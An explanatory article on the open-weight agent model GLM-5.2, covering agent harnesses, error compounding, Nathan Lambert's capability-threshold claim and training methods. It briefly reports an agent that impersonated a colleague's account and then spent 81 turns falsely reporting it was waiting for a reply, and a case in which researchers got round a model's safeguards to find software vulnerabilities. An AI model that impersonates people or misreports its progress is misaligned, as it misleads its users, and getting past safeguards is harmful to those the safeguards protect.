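# GLM-5.2 and the threshold for open-weight AI agents

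## What is GLM-5.2, and what is an open-weight agent?

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables it to answer questions, follow instructions and write software. What it has learned is stored as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's weights on the internet for anyone to download. It designed the model mainly for agent work, in which a model carries out a long task, usually programming, with little human help.

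In influential posts published within a week of the weights' release, the researcher Nathan Lambert and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged GLM-5.2 as an agent as much as a model. Lambert titled his *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026). In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that it was probably the strongest open model, but he had trouble finding tasks for which one would pick it.

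### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under a licence. A closed model stays on the servers of its maker, or of cloud companies with permission to offer it, and users send it text and get text back. The maker can alter a closed model, raise its price or switch it off, but can't do this to a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

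Z.ai chose the permissive MIT licence and includes its text with the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anyone may use, copy, modify, distribute or sell the model without paying Z.ai, as long as they include the copyright and permission notices. Z.ai gives no warranty. The company also advertises in the model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, that there are no regional limits.

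GLM-5.2 is not fully open source. Z.ai has not released the training data, as the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out, so outsiders can run the model and train it further but could not rebuild it from scratch. Few people own a computer that can run it, because the files come to 1.51 terabytes, so most users rent access from a company that hosts it. The programmer Simon Willison found nine such companies on a single marketplace the day after the weights came out, according to his *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

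### How an agent works

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, files and instructions, carries out the actions the model specifies, and sends back the results. Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, is a harness for programming. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results.

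For example, suppose a shop's software exports each month's orders to a spreadsheet but always omits the last one. The owner types a request to fix this. The harness passes the request to the model, along with descriptions of three tools, one for searching and reading files, one for editing them, and one for running commands. The model replies with text requesting a search for the word "export". The harness runs the search and returns a list of four files. The model requests the file most likely to contain the bug and finds a loop that stops one order too early. It sends back a correction, and the harness writes it to disk.

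The repair is still untested, so the model requests a run of the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software does what it should. Forty pass and one fails, with an error message that the sales report contains 32 orders instead of 31. The model opens the code for the sales report and finds that an earlier programmer had noticed the missing order and added it by hand, so it now appears twice. The model removes the workaround and runs the tests again. All 41 pass, and the model writes the owner a short summary and stops. The job took seven tool calls: search, read, edit, test, read, edit, test.

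The model has no memory between these calls, so each time the harness sends it the record so far, including the request, the files, the edits and the error messages. That record has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and also price model use by the token.

A bigger context window helps with long jobs, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, treats length as a property of the task and the window as a property of the model. A harness can run a very long job with a small window by summarising or discarding earlier steps, though this may lose a detail that matters later.

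Researchers define "agent" differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness, the software around the model, as part of the agent, while Chen and colleagues treat the agent and the harness as separate. The more important question is how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness. Chen and colleagues call this the most consequential open measurement problem in their field, and nobody had yet run the controlled comparison that would settle it.

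### Why small errors matter

The double-counted order did no harm because a test caught it. Without that test, the agent would have announced success and left the shop with a wrong sales report. A seven-step job has few chances for that kind of mistake. But GLM-5.2 is for long-horizon tasks, which take an agent hours and hundreds of steps, or thousands according to the technology news site The Decoder.

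The simplest model of the problem assumes that every step must succeed, and that each does so with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. A task of *N* steps then succeeds with probability *p* to the power *N*. Wang and colleagues use this formula to show that an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right falls below an even chance of finishing at 69 steps. The same arithmetic gives the other figures here:

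| Success rate per step | 7 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Chance of finishing falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 97% | 61% | 22% | 139 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once a model is already accurate, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but over 300 steps it takes an agent from nearly always failing to finishing about three times out of four. A modest upgrade, such as one from version 5.1 to version 5.2, could therefore change what people can use a model for.

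Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They can repair their mistakes, as the one in the shop did, which makes long jobs more feasible than the table suggests. But a mistake also makes further mistakes more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit.

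To show how much repair helps, they also give an example with made-up numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25 per cent chance per step of noticing and fixing an error, about six in ten are.

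In practice, agents have often been bad at noticing errors, and a formula with a fixed *p* doesn't describe this very well. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of older systems, using Anthropic's Claude to annotate them. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. In a separate example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

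### Z.ai and the GLM-5 series

Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It used the name Zhipu AI abroad until 2025 and still uses it in China. It became the first developer of large language models to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to Lv's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (2026). The first day's trading valued it at 7.4 billion US dollars. By then it had spent a year on the US Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face American export restrictions. Being on the Entity List bars it from buying Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026).

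GLM-5 came out on 11 February 2026, also under the MIT licence. It had about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, took text only, and had a context window of 200,000 tokens. GLM-5.1 followed in April. On its project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai says its earlier models tended to make quick gains on a hard problem and then get stuck, even with more time. It says GLM-5.1 kept improving over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls.

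Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. It is about the same size as the two models before it. The most visible change is the context window, which grew fivefold to 1 million tokens, or very roughly 700,000 English words. Z.ai also trained the model specifically to stay on one task for hours.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters according to Willison and the model card, or 744 billion according to Z.ai's project page, a difference that doesn't matter in practice. Only about 40 billion are active at a time, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through a small part of the model. According to Raschka, most of its 78 layers contain 256 blocks of parameters called experts. For every token, the model selects eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This reduces computation but not memory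 use, since all the parameters must stay in memory in case the next token needs different experts.

GLM-5.2 accepts only text, so it cannot process screenshots of the web pages it builds. When Lambert ran it inside Claude Code, the harness sometimes tried to send it images, which broke the session and forced him to clear the context by hand. Users can set how much the model thinks before it acts to High or Max, which is the default, or turn thinking off.

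### The closed rivals and the missing Fable 5

Reviewers mostly compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, from Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, ranked above these models. The table in Z.ai's model card includes Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Fable 5.

By the time GLM-5.2 appeared, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the order.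 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions, for all customers.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Still, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

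Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers one day after the strongest public model became unavailable. Lambert suspected that Z.ai had rushed the release to exploit the mood. The timing may have contributed to the early praise, but probably not much, since Opus 4.8 remained on sale throughout.

### Who Lambert and Mowshowitz are

Lambert writes Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, especially open ones. When he wrote his GLM-5.2 post, he was preparing a course on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. He released a paper the same day on training agents that work through a computer's command line. He thinks people should cheer for open models by default, though he acknowledges that they may become frightening as they improve.

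Mowshowitz writes a newsletter in which he reviews new models at length. He collects benchmark results, asks his readers and followers for their experiences, quotes both the enthusiastic and the disappointed, and then gives his own view. He worries about AI as a threat to human existence and wants the most advanced models regulated, and he endorses a congressional candidate on those grounds in the same post. His rule of thumb also counts against models like GLM-5.2. He assumes that an open model's benchmark scores show the most it could be worth, and that it will turn out worse in nearly everything except speed and price. Mowshowitz relied on test scores and other people's reports, whereas Lambert had used GLM-5.2 on his own course material before he praised it.

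## What threshold did Nathan Lambert say it had crossed?

In his Interconnects post of 22 June, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.2 was the first open model to be as useful an agent as Claude Opus 4.5 had been inside Claude Code around the start of 2026. He had published this threshold for open models four weeks earlier.

### Opus 4.5 as the yardstick

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and over the next few weeks programmers became very excited about using it inside Claude Code. Lambert, who had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months by then, shared their excitement. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, he compared the feeling to trying ChatGPT for the first time, except that he now typed a request and got back working software. *November Inflection* (2026) is a similar account by a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

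People were also starting to use Claude Code for email, calendars and notes. It can control most of a computer through the command line. That is why Lambert writes of a "general agent" even though the harness is for programming.

*November Inflection* quotes Simon Willison, who thought the models of that November were only incrementally better than earlier ones but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which they could solve many harder programming problems. One reason such lines might exist is that more reliable agents need less supervision. A user has to watch an agent closely, and saves little time, if it botches every third job, but can get on with something else if it botches one in thirty. Lambert makes a similar argument about GLM-5.2. Its version number suggested a routine update of GLM-5.1, but in his experience a small change in training and test scores can open up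 many new uses.

The threshold depends on the harness, Claude Code, as well as the model. Lambert noticed that the jump in Claude Code seemed to come weeks after Anthropic added Opus 4.5, and he suspected that a small change to the product had caused it. He tried GLM-5.2 in Claude Code in June 2026, after Anthropic had worked on the harness for another half-year, so some of what impressed him may have been due to Claude Code.

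### A forecast that was too pessimistic

Lambert is an advocate of open models, but he had been sceptical of the excitement around them. In February, when GLM-5 came out, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that a new open model causes a stir every four to six months and that he always finds the story overblown. He picked out coding as the one field where open models would stay close behind, since there is plenty of public code to train on and a computer can check whether a program works. Around the same time, he told Turing Post that using Claude Code with Opus 4.5 was very different from playing with an open model.

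Lambert set out the test on 26 May, in Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2026). If open models reached the level of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at prices as low as $5 a month, he wrote, "there will be an explosion in usage". He liked this test because it didn't depend on benchmarks that people could argue about. Five or six months had passed without an open equivalent, and he guessed that the wait would be "closer to 12+ months", because the best closed models were so robust. Even Google had no real competitor to Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Google couldn't build one soon, he didn't expect the makers of open models to either.

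He was still saying much the same on 1 June. In Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), he wrote that many businesses wanted to switch to open models, but that the models were not good enough at tasks unlike those in their training.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 15 days later. Lambert was probably counting his 12 months from the Opus 4.5 moment, in which case he was off by about half a year. He admitted he was surprised, since he had expected the American companies' growing supply of chips to widen their lead. His verdict deserves more weight because he had named the test in advance and predicted that open models would take longer to pass it.

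In his June post, Lambert leaves out one condition of his earlier test, the price of 5 dollars a month, and doesn't say what GLM-5.2 cost him. So even if the model was as good as Opus 4.5 had been, readers can't tell from the post whether it was cheap enough for the explosion he had forecast.

### The trial

Lambert's central claim in the June post is that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that "feels right in coding harnesses as a general agent". He had used it to work on material for his course on post-training, with Claude Code as the harness. He connected Claude Code to Fireworks, a company that hosts open models and charges for access. He wrote that the setup was very easy and that the model's abilities "immediately felt right".

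The only fault Lambert described was that images broke his sessions, which he considered minor. The problem came partly from Claude Code and partly from his own project's documentation. But clearing the context erases an agent's record of its work so far, which would be a nuisance in a short session and could be much worse several hours into a long one. He hadn't yet settled on a harness or a hosting company.

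This is weak evidence for a threshold. Lambert doesn't say how many tasks he gave the model, how long they took, how often he had to step in or how Opus 4.5 would have done on them. Preparing a course is also a different job from repairing a large program that other people depend on.

The word "first" has even less support. Lambert says he was overdue in trying recent open models such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.7, so he may never have given GLM-5.2's closest rivals the same trial, and GLM-5.1 might have felt right to him too.

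Lambert also relied on other people's opinions. Nearly every commentator and researcher he respected had praised GLM-5.2 after using it. The chief executive of Vercel, a web-hosting company, was "almost shocked" at how well it wrote code. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that follows hundreds of AI accounts on Twitter, reported on 18 June that several practitioners had independently called it the first open-weight model that seemed close to the frontier in daily use. This makes it unlikely that Lambert was just lucky with his tasks. But people in this small community read one another's posts, and Latent Space described a consensus only two days after the weights were released. Lambert himself tried the model partly because the hype had become too much to ignore.

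Lambert also cited community rankings, although he calls benchmarks "half dead". On the agent leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models, GLM-5.2 was the only open model among the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. It matched Opus 4.8, but it was running at Max reasoning effort while Opus 4.8 had thinking turned off. It beat Claude Fable 5 on Design Arena, though Lambert warned that designers have mixed opinions of that ranking. He gave no figures comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 in the same harness, which is the comparison needed to test his threshold.

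### How one could measure "feels right"

Lambert has long thought that the usual tests don't measure an agent's best qualities. In his March review of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Interconnects, 2026), he praised the model's speed, context handling and coding, but still enjoyed Claude a little more, "for ways that'll never show up on benchmarks".

A better experiment could reveal some of those ways. Researchers could give Opus 4.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2 the same real jobs in the same version of Claude Code, without telling users which model they had. They could measure how many jobs each model finished without help, how often users had to intervene, and how much of the work was still in use a month later. The jobs would have to involve only text, because a screenshot would reveal which model was GLM-5.2. Repeating the trial with the December 2025 version of Claude Code would show how much of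 the improvement came from the harness.

The choice of jobs would matter a lot. Florian Brand, who writes about open models with Lambert, has pointed out that many benchmarks specify the exact goal, while a few require a model to explore before it's clear what the solution looks like. He was discussing a later Kimi model, but the distinction applies here too. A model could do very well on the first kind of job and still frustrate a user with only a vague idea of what they want.

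Usage would be another measure, and Lambert had said in May that real-world use was becoming the true test. Usage data is easier to collect than blind trial results but harder to interpret, because people may choose a model because it is cheap or fast, or because the US government has just made the best one unavailable.

### The comparisons with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2

Lambert wrote that only one earlier open model, DeepSeek R1, had become so clear a focus of discussion. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, an approach OpenAI had championed with its o1 model. The day after R1's release, Lambert welcomed it as the true replication of o1 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*.

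Lambert sees GLM-5.2 as a repeat of R1, which was the first open model to offer a credible alternative to o1. He attributed much of Anthropic's record revenue growth to Claude Code and wrote that Anthropic had the only model that could really do the kind of work Claude Code does, though in May he had put Codex in the same class. He considers GLM-5.2 the first credible open alternative for that work.

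In July 2025 Lambert had also used the phrase "DeepSeek moment" for Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. In *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, on Interconnects, he argued that much of the Western world would have to change its expectations again. K2 impressed him because it seemed to show that a big advance could come from any of China's AI companies. In June 2026 he wrote that GLM-5.2 had "well exceeded" that moment and was "more of a one way door for AI progress".

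Lambert doesn't explain what he means by a "one-way door", which is usually a step that nobody can reverse. He probably means that agents of this quality will from now on be available outside a few American companies, and that developers will plan accordingly. He can't mean only that nobody can recall the weights, since that was also true of R1 and K2 once people had downloaded them.

He hadn't thought this was inevitable. A reasoning model like R1 depends mostly on training, but a good agent also needs tools and a harness that suit the model, and models had become larger and much more expensive to build. Companies such as Anthropic make both the model and the harness and can fit each to the other, while an open model has to work in software that other people wrote. GLM-5.2 worked even in Claude Code, a competitor's product.

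The comparison with R1 is more about the reaction and the kind of ability than about how close each model came to the best closed ones. Mowshowitz thought GLM-5.2 was probably closer than R1 had been, but Lambert seems to disagree. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it would be the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1, which implies that GLM-5.2 had been further away.

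### What he predicted

In the June post, Lambert expected the first business effect to be pressure on prices, at companies that encourage their staff to use as much AI as possible. He didn't think this would stop Anthropic from growing, because demand was so strong. He expected the winners to be the companies that host open models or help customers train them further, such as Fireworks, Together, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect.

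| Prediction in June 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI put more pressure on closed developers' prices | Closed developers keep their prices and their bulk customers |
| Anthropic's revenue still grows strongly | Revenue stalls because customers have moved to open models |
| Companies that host or adapt open models gain business | Their sales grow no faster than before |
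| The effects take a long time to reach the wider economy | Most large companies switch within a few months |
| More open models of this kind arrive soon | GLM-5.2 remains the only one for a year |

Most of these predictions are vague. Lambert gives no figure for the price pressure and doesn't say how long "a long time" is, so only a very clear result could prove him wrong. The last prediction is the easiest to check.

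The slow spread through the economy that he describes also seems at odds with the "explosion in usage" he had forecast in May. The 1 June post suggests how both could happen. A programmer can switch models in an afternoon, but a company has to find a model that is good enough for a particular task and then build a system around it. This is expensive, so companies tend not to replace the model.

Lambert also argued in that post that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and said he would pay $2,000 a month himself. If he is right, GLM-5.2 wouldn't win over many of Claude Code's keenest users, and the price pressure would come from routine work. Lambert noted in June that people were already using different models for planning, for the main programming and for subagents, the helpers that take on smaller jobs for the main agent.

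### How his view changed

Brand was less impressed than Lambert had been. In their podcast of 22 July, *Open models recap*, he put GLM-5.2 at roughly the level of Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper line below Opus. He used it often because he had access to a very fast copy, and found it good for cleaning up code and other grunt work. For bigger jobs he suggested Kimi K3 as the main agent, with GLM-5.2 as its subagent. This doesn't quite contradict Lambert, since a Sonnet model from mid-2026 may have been as good as the Opus of the previous November, but the role Brand described is much more modest than that of a general agent. Lambert himself called GLM-5.2 "a story unfolding" and said that people he met in San Francisco used it for part of their work.

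Lambert still held his view of the threshold after newer open models had overtaken GLM-5.2. On 17 October, he wrote that open-ended agents were "finally real" and that they became so at about the level of GLM-5.2 (Lambert, 2026).

Lambert became more cautious about how general these agents were. On 28 October he wrote that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, had made open models look better than they were. He said the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still "a major step ahead" in flexibility and reliability. He was less confident in open models for other office work than for coding, where he thought they were far more competitive. In June he had called GLM-5.2 a general agent without that qualification, after trying it on a course, which is partly office work.

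He also came to put more emphasis on a different use, in which companies train open models further for their own agent tasks. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, from August, he described companies doing this with models such as the GLM-5 series. He thought closed models would most likely keep the most valuable work, including software engineering, while open ones would run specialised agents on companies' private data. On 2 December, Lambert (2026) said that the business of adapting open models in this way was "taking off".

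## How was it trained to work on one task for hours?

GLM-5.2 is about the same size as GLM-5.1, so size can't explain any advantage on long jobs. Z.ai reduced the computation needed to process a long record, sped up the writing of new text, and changed the reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Outsiders can check the speed because the weights are public. The effect of the new training is harder to judge because the best evidence comes from much smaller models.

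### Choosing which tokens to read

Each of GLM-5.2's 78 layers uses an operation called attention to draw in information from earlier tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier token, so a record twice as long takes about four times the computation. This is a problem for agents, whose records grow with every file they open.

GLM-5 already used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design from the company DeepSeek that splits attention into two stages. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one. The layer then applies its main attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At GLM-5.2's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, that is one token in 512.

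Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 overstates the case when it calls this "lossless by construction". Its reason is that the indexer can pick a token from anywhere in the record, but a layer gets nothing from the tokens its indexer leaves out. Z.ai's own test results were mixed. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the switch to sparse attention raised the base model's score on one question-answering test from 79.7 to 86.0 but lowered it on another from 66.3 to 63.0.

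Each indexer uses little compute, but it still has to score every token in the record. With a full window and an indexer in each of its 78 layers, the model would compute about 82 million relevance scores for every new token.

### IndexShare

Most of those scores are redundant. *IndexCache*, a study from Tsinghua University and Z.ai (Bai, Dong et al., 2026), found that neighbouring layers chose 70 to 100 per cent of the same tokens. The researchers removed most of the indexers and had the layers without one reuse an earlier layer's selection. On a model with 30 billion parameters and a prompt of 200,000 tokens, keeping a quarter of the indexers cut the time to process the prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised the output speed from 58 to 86 tokens per second.

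Z.ai built this idea into GLM-5.2 under the name IndexShare. One layer runs an indexer, and the next three reuse its list of tokens. As Raschka explains, those three still compute their own attention over the listed tokens, so each can extract different information.

The 78 layers don't divide evenly into groups of four, so the pattern must have exceptions. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 layers with an indexer and 57 without. Those numbers fit a layout in which the first two layers each run their own indexer and the other 76 form 19 groups of four, with one indexer per group. That gives 2 + 19 = 21 indexers and 19 × 3 = 57 layers that reuse a list. Removing about 73 per cent of the indexers cuts the scores per token from 82 million to 22 million.

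Z.ai says IndexShare cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of 1 million tokens. Raschka warns that this is an estimate of the arithmetic and that users shouldn't expect the model to run 2.9 times as fast. The memory needed for a long record also doesn't shrink in proportion.

LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports a smaller gain, measured by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. In their tests, GLM-5.2 ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on coding sessions that began with about 80,000 tokens, partly because of a better way of drafting text, described below. IndexShare should help more in longer sessions, where indexers account for more of the work.

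Sharing a selection can harm quality if the model hasn't trained for it. When Bai, Dong and colleagues kept only every fourth indexer in GLM-5 without retraining, its average on five long-context tests fell from 78.4 to 72.7. Its score on GraphWalks, one of the five, fell from 92.7 to 74.9. When they chose more carefully which indexers to keep, the average rose back to 78.0.

Training the remaining indexers also works. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the team trained each one to match the average attention pattern of all the layers that used its list. The model then scored 50.6 on the long-context tests with every fourth indexer kept, against 51.0 for a version with all its indexers. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, in which pairs of layers shared a selection. That model found a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens 96 per cent of the time with such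 training and 70 per cent without it.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with IndexShare on sequences of 128,000 tokens, so the model probably lost little at that length. These experiments don't show what happens near 1 million tokens. Other designs may also work better, such as the one in *LatentIndex* (2026), where layers share some of the indexer's data but still make their own selections. In GLM-5, this captured more of the important tokens than reusing selections did, but GLM-5, unlike GLM-5.2, had not been trained with reuse.

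### Drafting several tokens at once

A model normally needs a full pass through its layers to write one token. It spends much of that pass fetching parameters from memory, so checking several tokens together takes little longer than writing one. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up writing. In GLM-5.2, a small extra layer drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them in a single pass. The model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the process starts again.

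The usual rule for checking drafted tokens is rejection sampling. If the draft layer gave a token probability *q* and the full model gives it *p*, the full model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). For example, a token with *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.3 is accepted half the time. After a rejection, the full model draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft layer gave too low a probability. The final text has the same probabilities as if the full model had written it alone, so drafting makes the model faster without changing the quality of its text.

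The average chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Z.ai trained the draft layer to reduce this distance, which increases the number of accepted tokens.

It also published an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a design to see what they contribute:

| Draft layer | Tokens accepted per step | Gain |
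|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.56 | – |
| With a shared token selection and shared cache | 5.10 | 0.54 |
| With rejection sampling as well | 5.29 | 0.19 |
| With training on total variation distance as well | 5.47 | 0.18 |

The total gain is 20 per cent. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 1,830 passes through the full model instead of 2,190. The largest gain comes from two changes together, reusing the list of selected tokens and reusing the cache, which stores earlier results so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The table doesn't show how much each contributed, and adding the changes in a different order might have divided the gain differently.

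The SGLang developers' experience supports the overall figure. They often saw GLM-5.2 accept five or more tokens at a time, and they found that reusing the selection reduced the compute for each drafting step by a factor of up to 1.9 in long sessions.

### Practising on long jobs

Reinforcement learning for a coding agent needs tasks that a computer can grade. For GLM-5, Z.ai built more than 10,000 of them from real bug reports and feature requests in nine programming languages. Each task includes a working copy of the project and tests that check whether the agent has succeeded. Each attempt, called a rollout, usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful rollouts.

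The rollouts vary greatly in length. Suppose seven agents finish in 20 minutes and the eighth takes three hours. If training had to wait for all of them, most of the chips would stand idle for two hours and 40 minutes. Z.ai's training system, slime, avoids this by running rollouts and training on separate chips, so it can train on finished rollouts while others continue. For GLM-5, it handled more than 1,000 rollouts at once. Z.ai has published slime's code, so other developers can use it.

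The drawback is that the model changes during a long rollout, so one version may write the beginning and another the end. Learning from choices the current model would almost never make can destabilise training. Z.ai therefore compares the probability the current model gives each token with the probability given by the version that wrote it, and ignores the token if the ratio is too far from 1. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed ratios between 0.2 and 4 in the coding experiments in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. When training GLM-5, Z.ai also discarded rollouts that had begun under a very old version or failed because the test environment crashed.

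Sparse attention caused another problem, because fast routines for choosing the top 2,048 tokens can return slightly different lists for the same input. With these routines, GLM-5's performance dropped sharply after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always returned the same list and stopped training the indexers during this stage.

### GRPO and its trouble with long rollouts

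A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task was. A common solution is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the results. The advantage of rollout *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its choices, is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

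If one of four rollouts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

GLM-5's training used this formula for reasoning problems, with 32 attempts in each group. For agent tasks, it used a simpler version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

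GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful repair or an hour of wasted work. This matters more for a job with hundreds of steps than for a short answer. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, which brings back the delay that slime was meant to remove. Meanwhile, training continues to update the model, so the finished rollouts become out of date.

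Long jobs also rely on compaction, in which the harness summarises or discards earlier steps. This can help even before the context window is full. Z.ai found that GLM-5's accuracy on web research fell substantially in very long contexts, such as those over 100,000 tokens. Deleting all but the last five rounds of search results raised its score on one test from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent.

Compaction complicates training, though, because it cuts a rollout into several pieces, each starting from a different summary. Suppose four attempts at the same task produce one, two, three and six pieces. If GRPO averages over the 12 pieces, the longest attempt counts six times. If it averages over the four attempts, all six pieces of the longest one get the same advantage, including any in which the agent went badly wrong. Comparing the pieces directly would be unfair because they start from different points.

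### PPO and the critic

For GLM-5.2, Z.ai switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that doesn't need a group. It uses a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the work done so far. If the critic's prediction rises after a step, the step probably helped. The critic can make separate estimates for each piece of a compacted rollout, however many pieces there are.

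PPO turns the predictions into advantages in two stages. Write *V*ₜ for the critic's prediction before token *t*, and *r*ₜ for any reward that arrives with the token. The immediate surprise is

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

and the advantage adds a share of the later surprises:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλ*A*ₜ₊₁

The number γ discounts future rewards, and λ sets how much credit or blame passes back to earlier tokens. Suppose that an agent finds a bug, makes a bad edit, then repairs the edit and passes the tests. Treat each step as one token, with γ = 1. Hou, Li and colleagues set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), which is 0.78 for three tokens. The critic's predictions here are made up:

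| Step | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.35 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.07 |
| Repairs it and passes | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.60 |

GRPO would reward all three steps equally. With the critic, the bad edit gets almost no encouragement, even though the rollout succeeded.

Hou, Li and colleagues skip text the model didn't write when they calculate advantages, and link the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. Otherwise the critic would have to predict the value of half-finished error messages, which would add noise.

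The disadvantage of PPO is that errors in the critic's estimates lead to bad updates to the main model. The critic can also take as much memory as the main model. Hou, Li and colleagues trained their critic on a lot of data beforehand, then updated it twice for every update of the main model. They also froze its attention layers, where training had been unstable.

### Did the critic help?

The two lead authors did this work as interns at Z.ai, and the paper reports that Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks. But the published comparisons use a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, that model solved 23.0 per cent before training, 27.0 per cent after GRPO with the filter for unlikely tokens, and 29.8 per cent with the critic. GRPO without the filter did worse, and its performance collapsed after about 160 steps.

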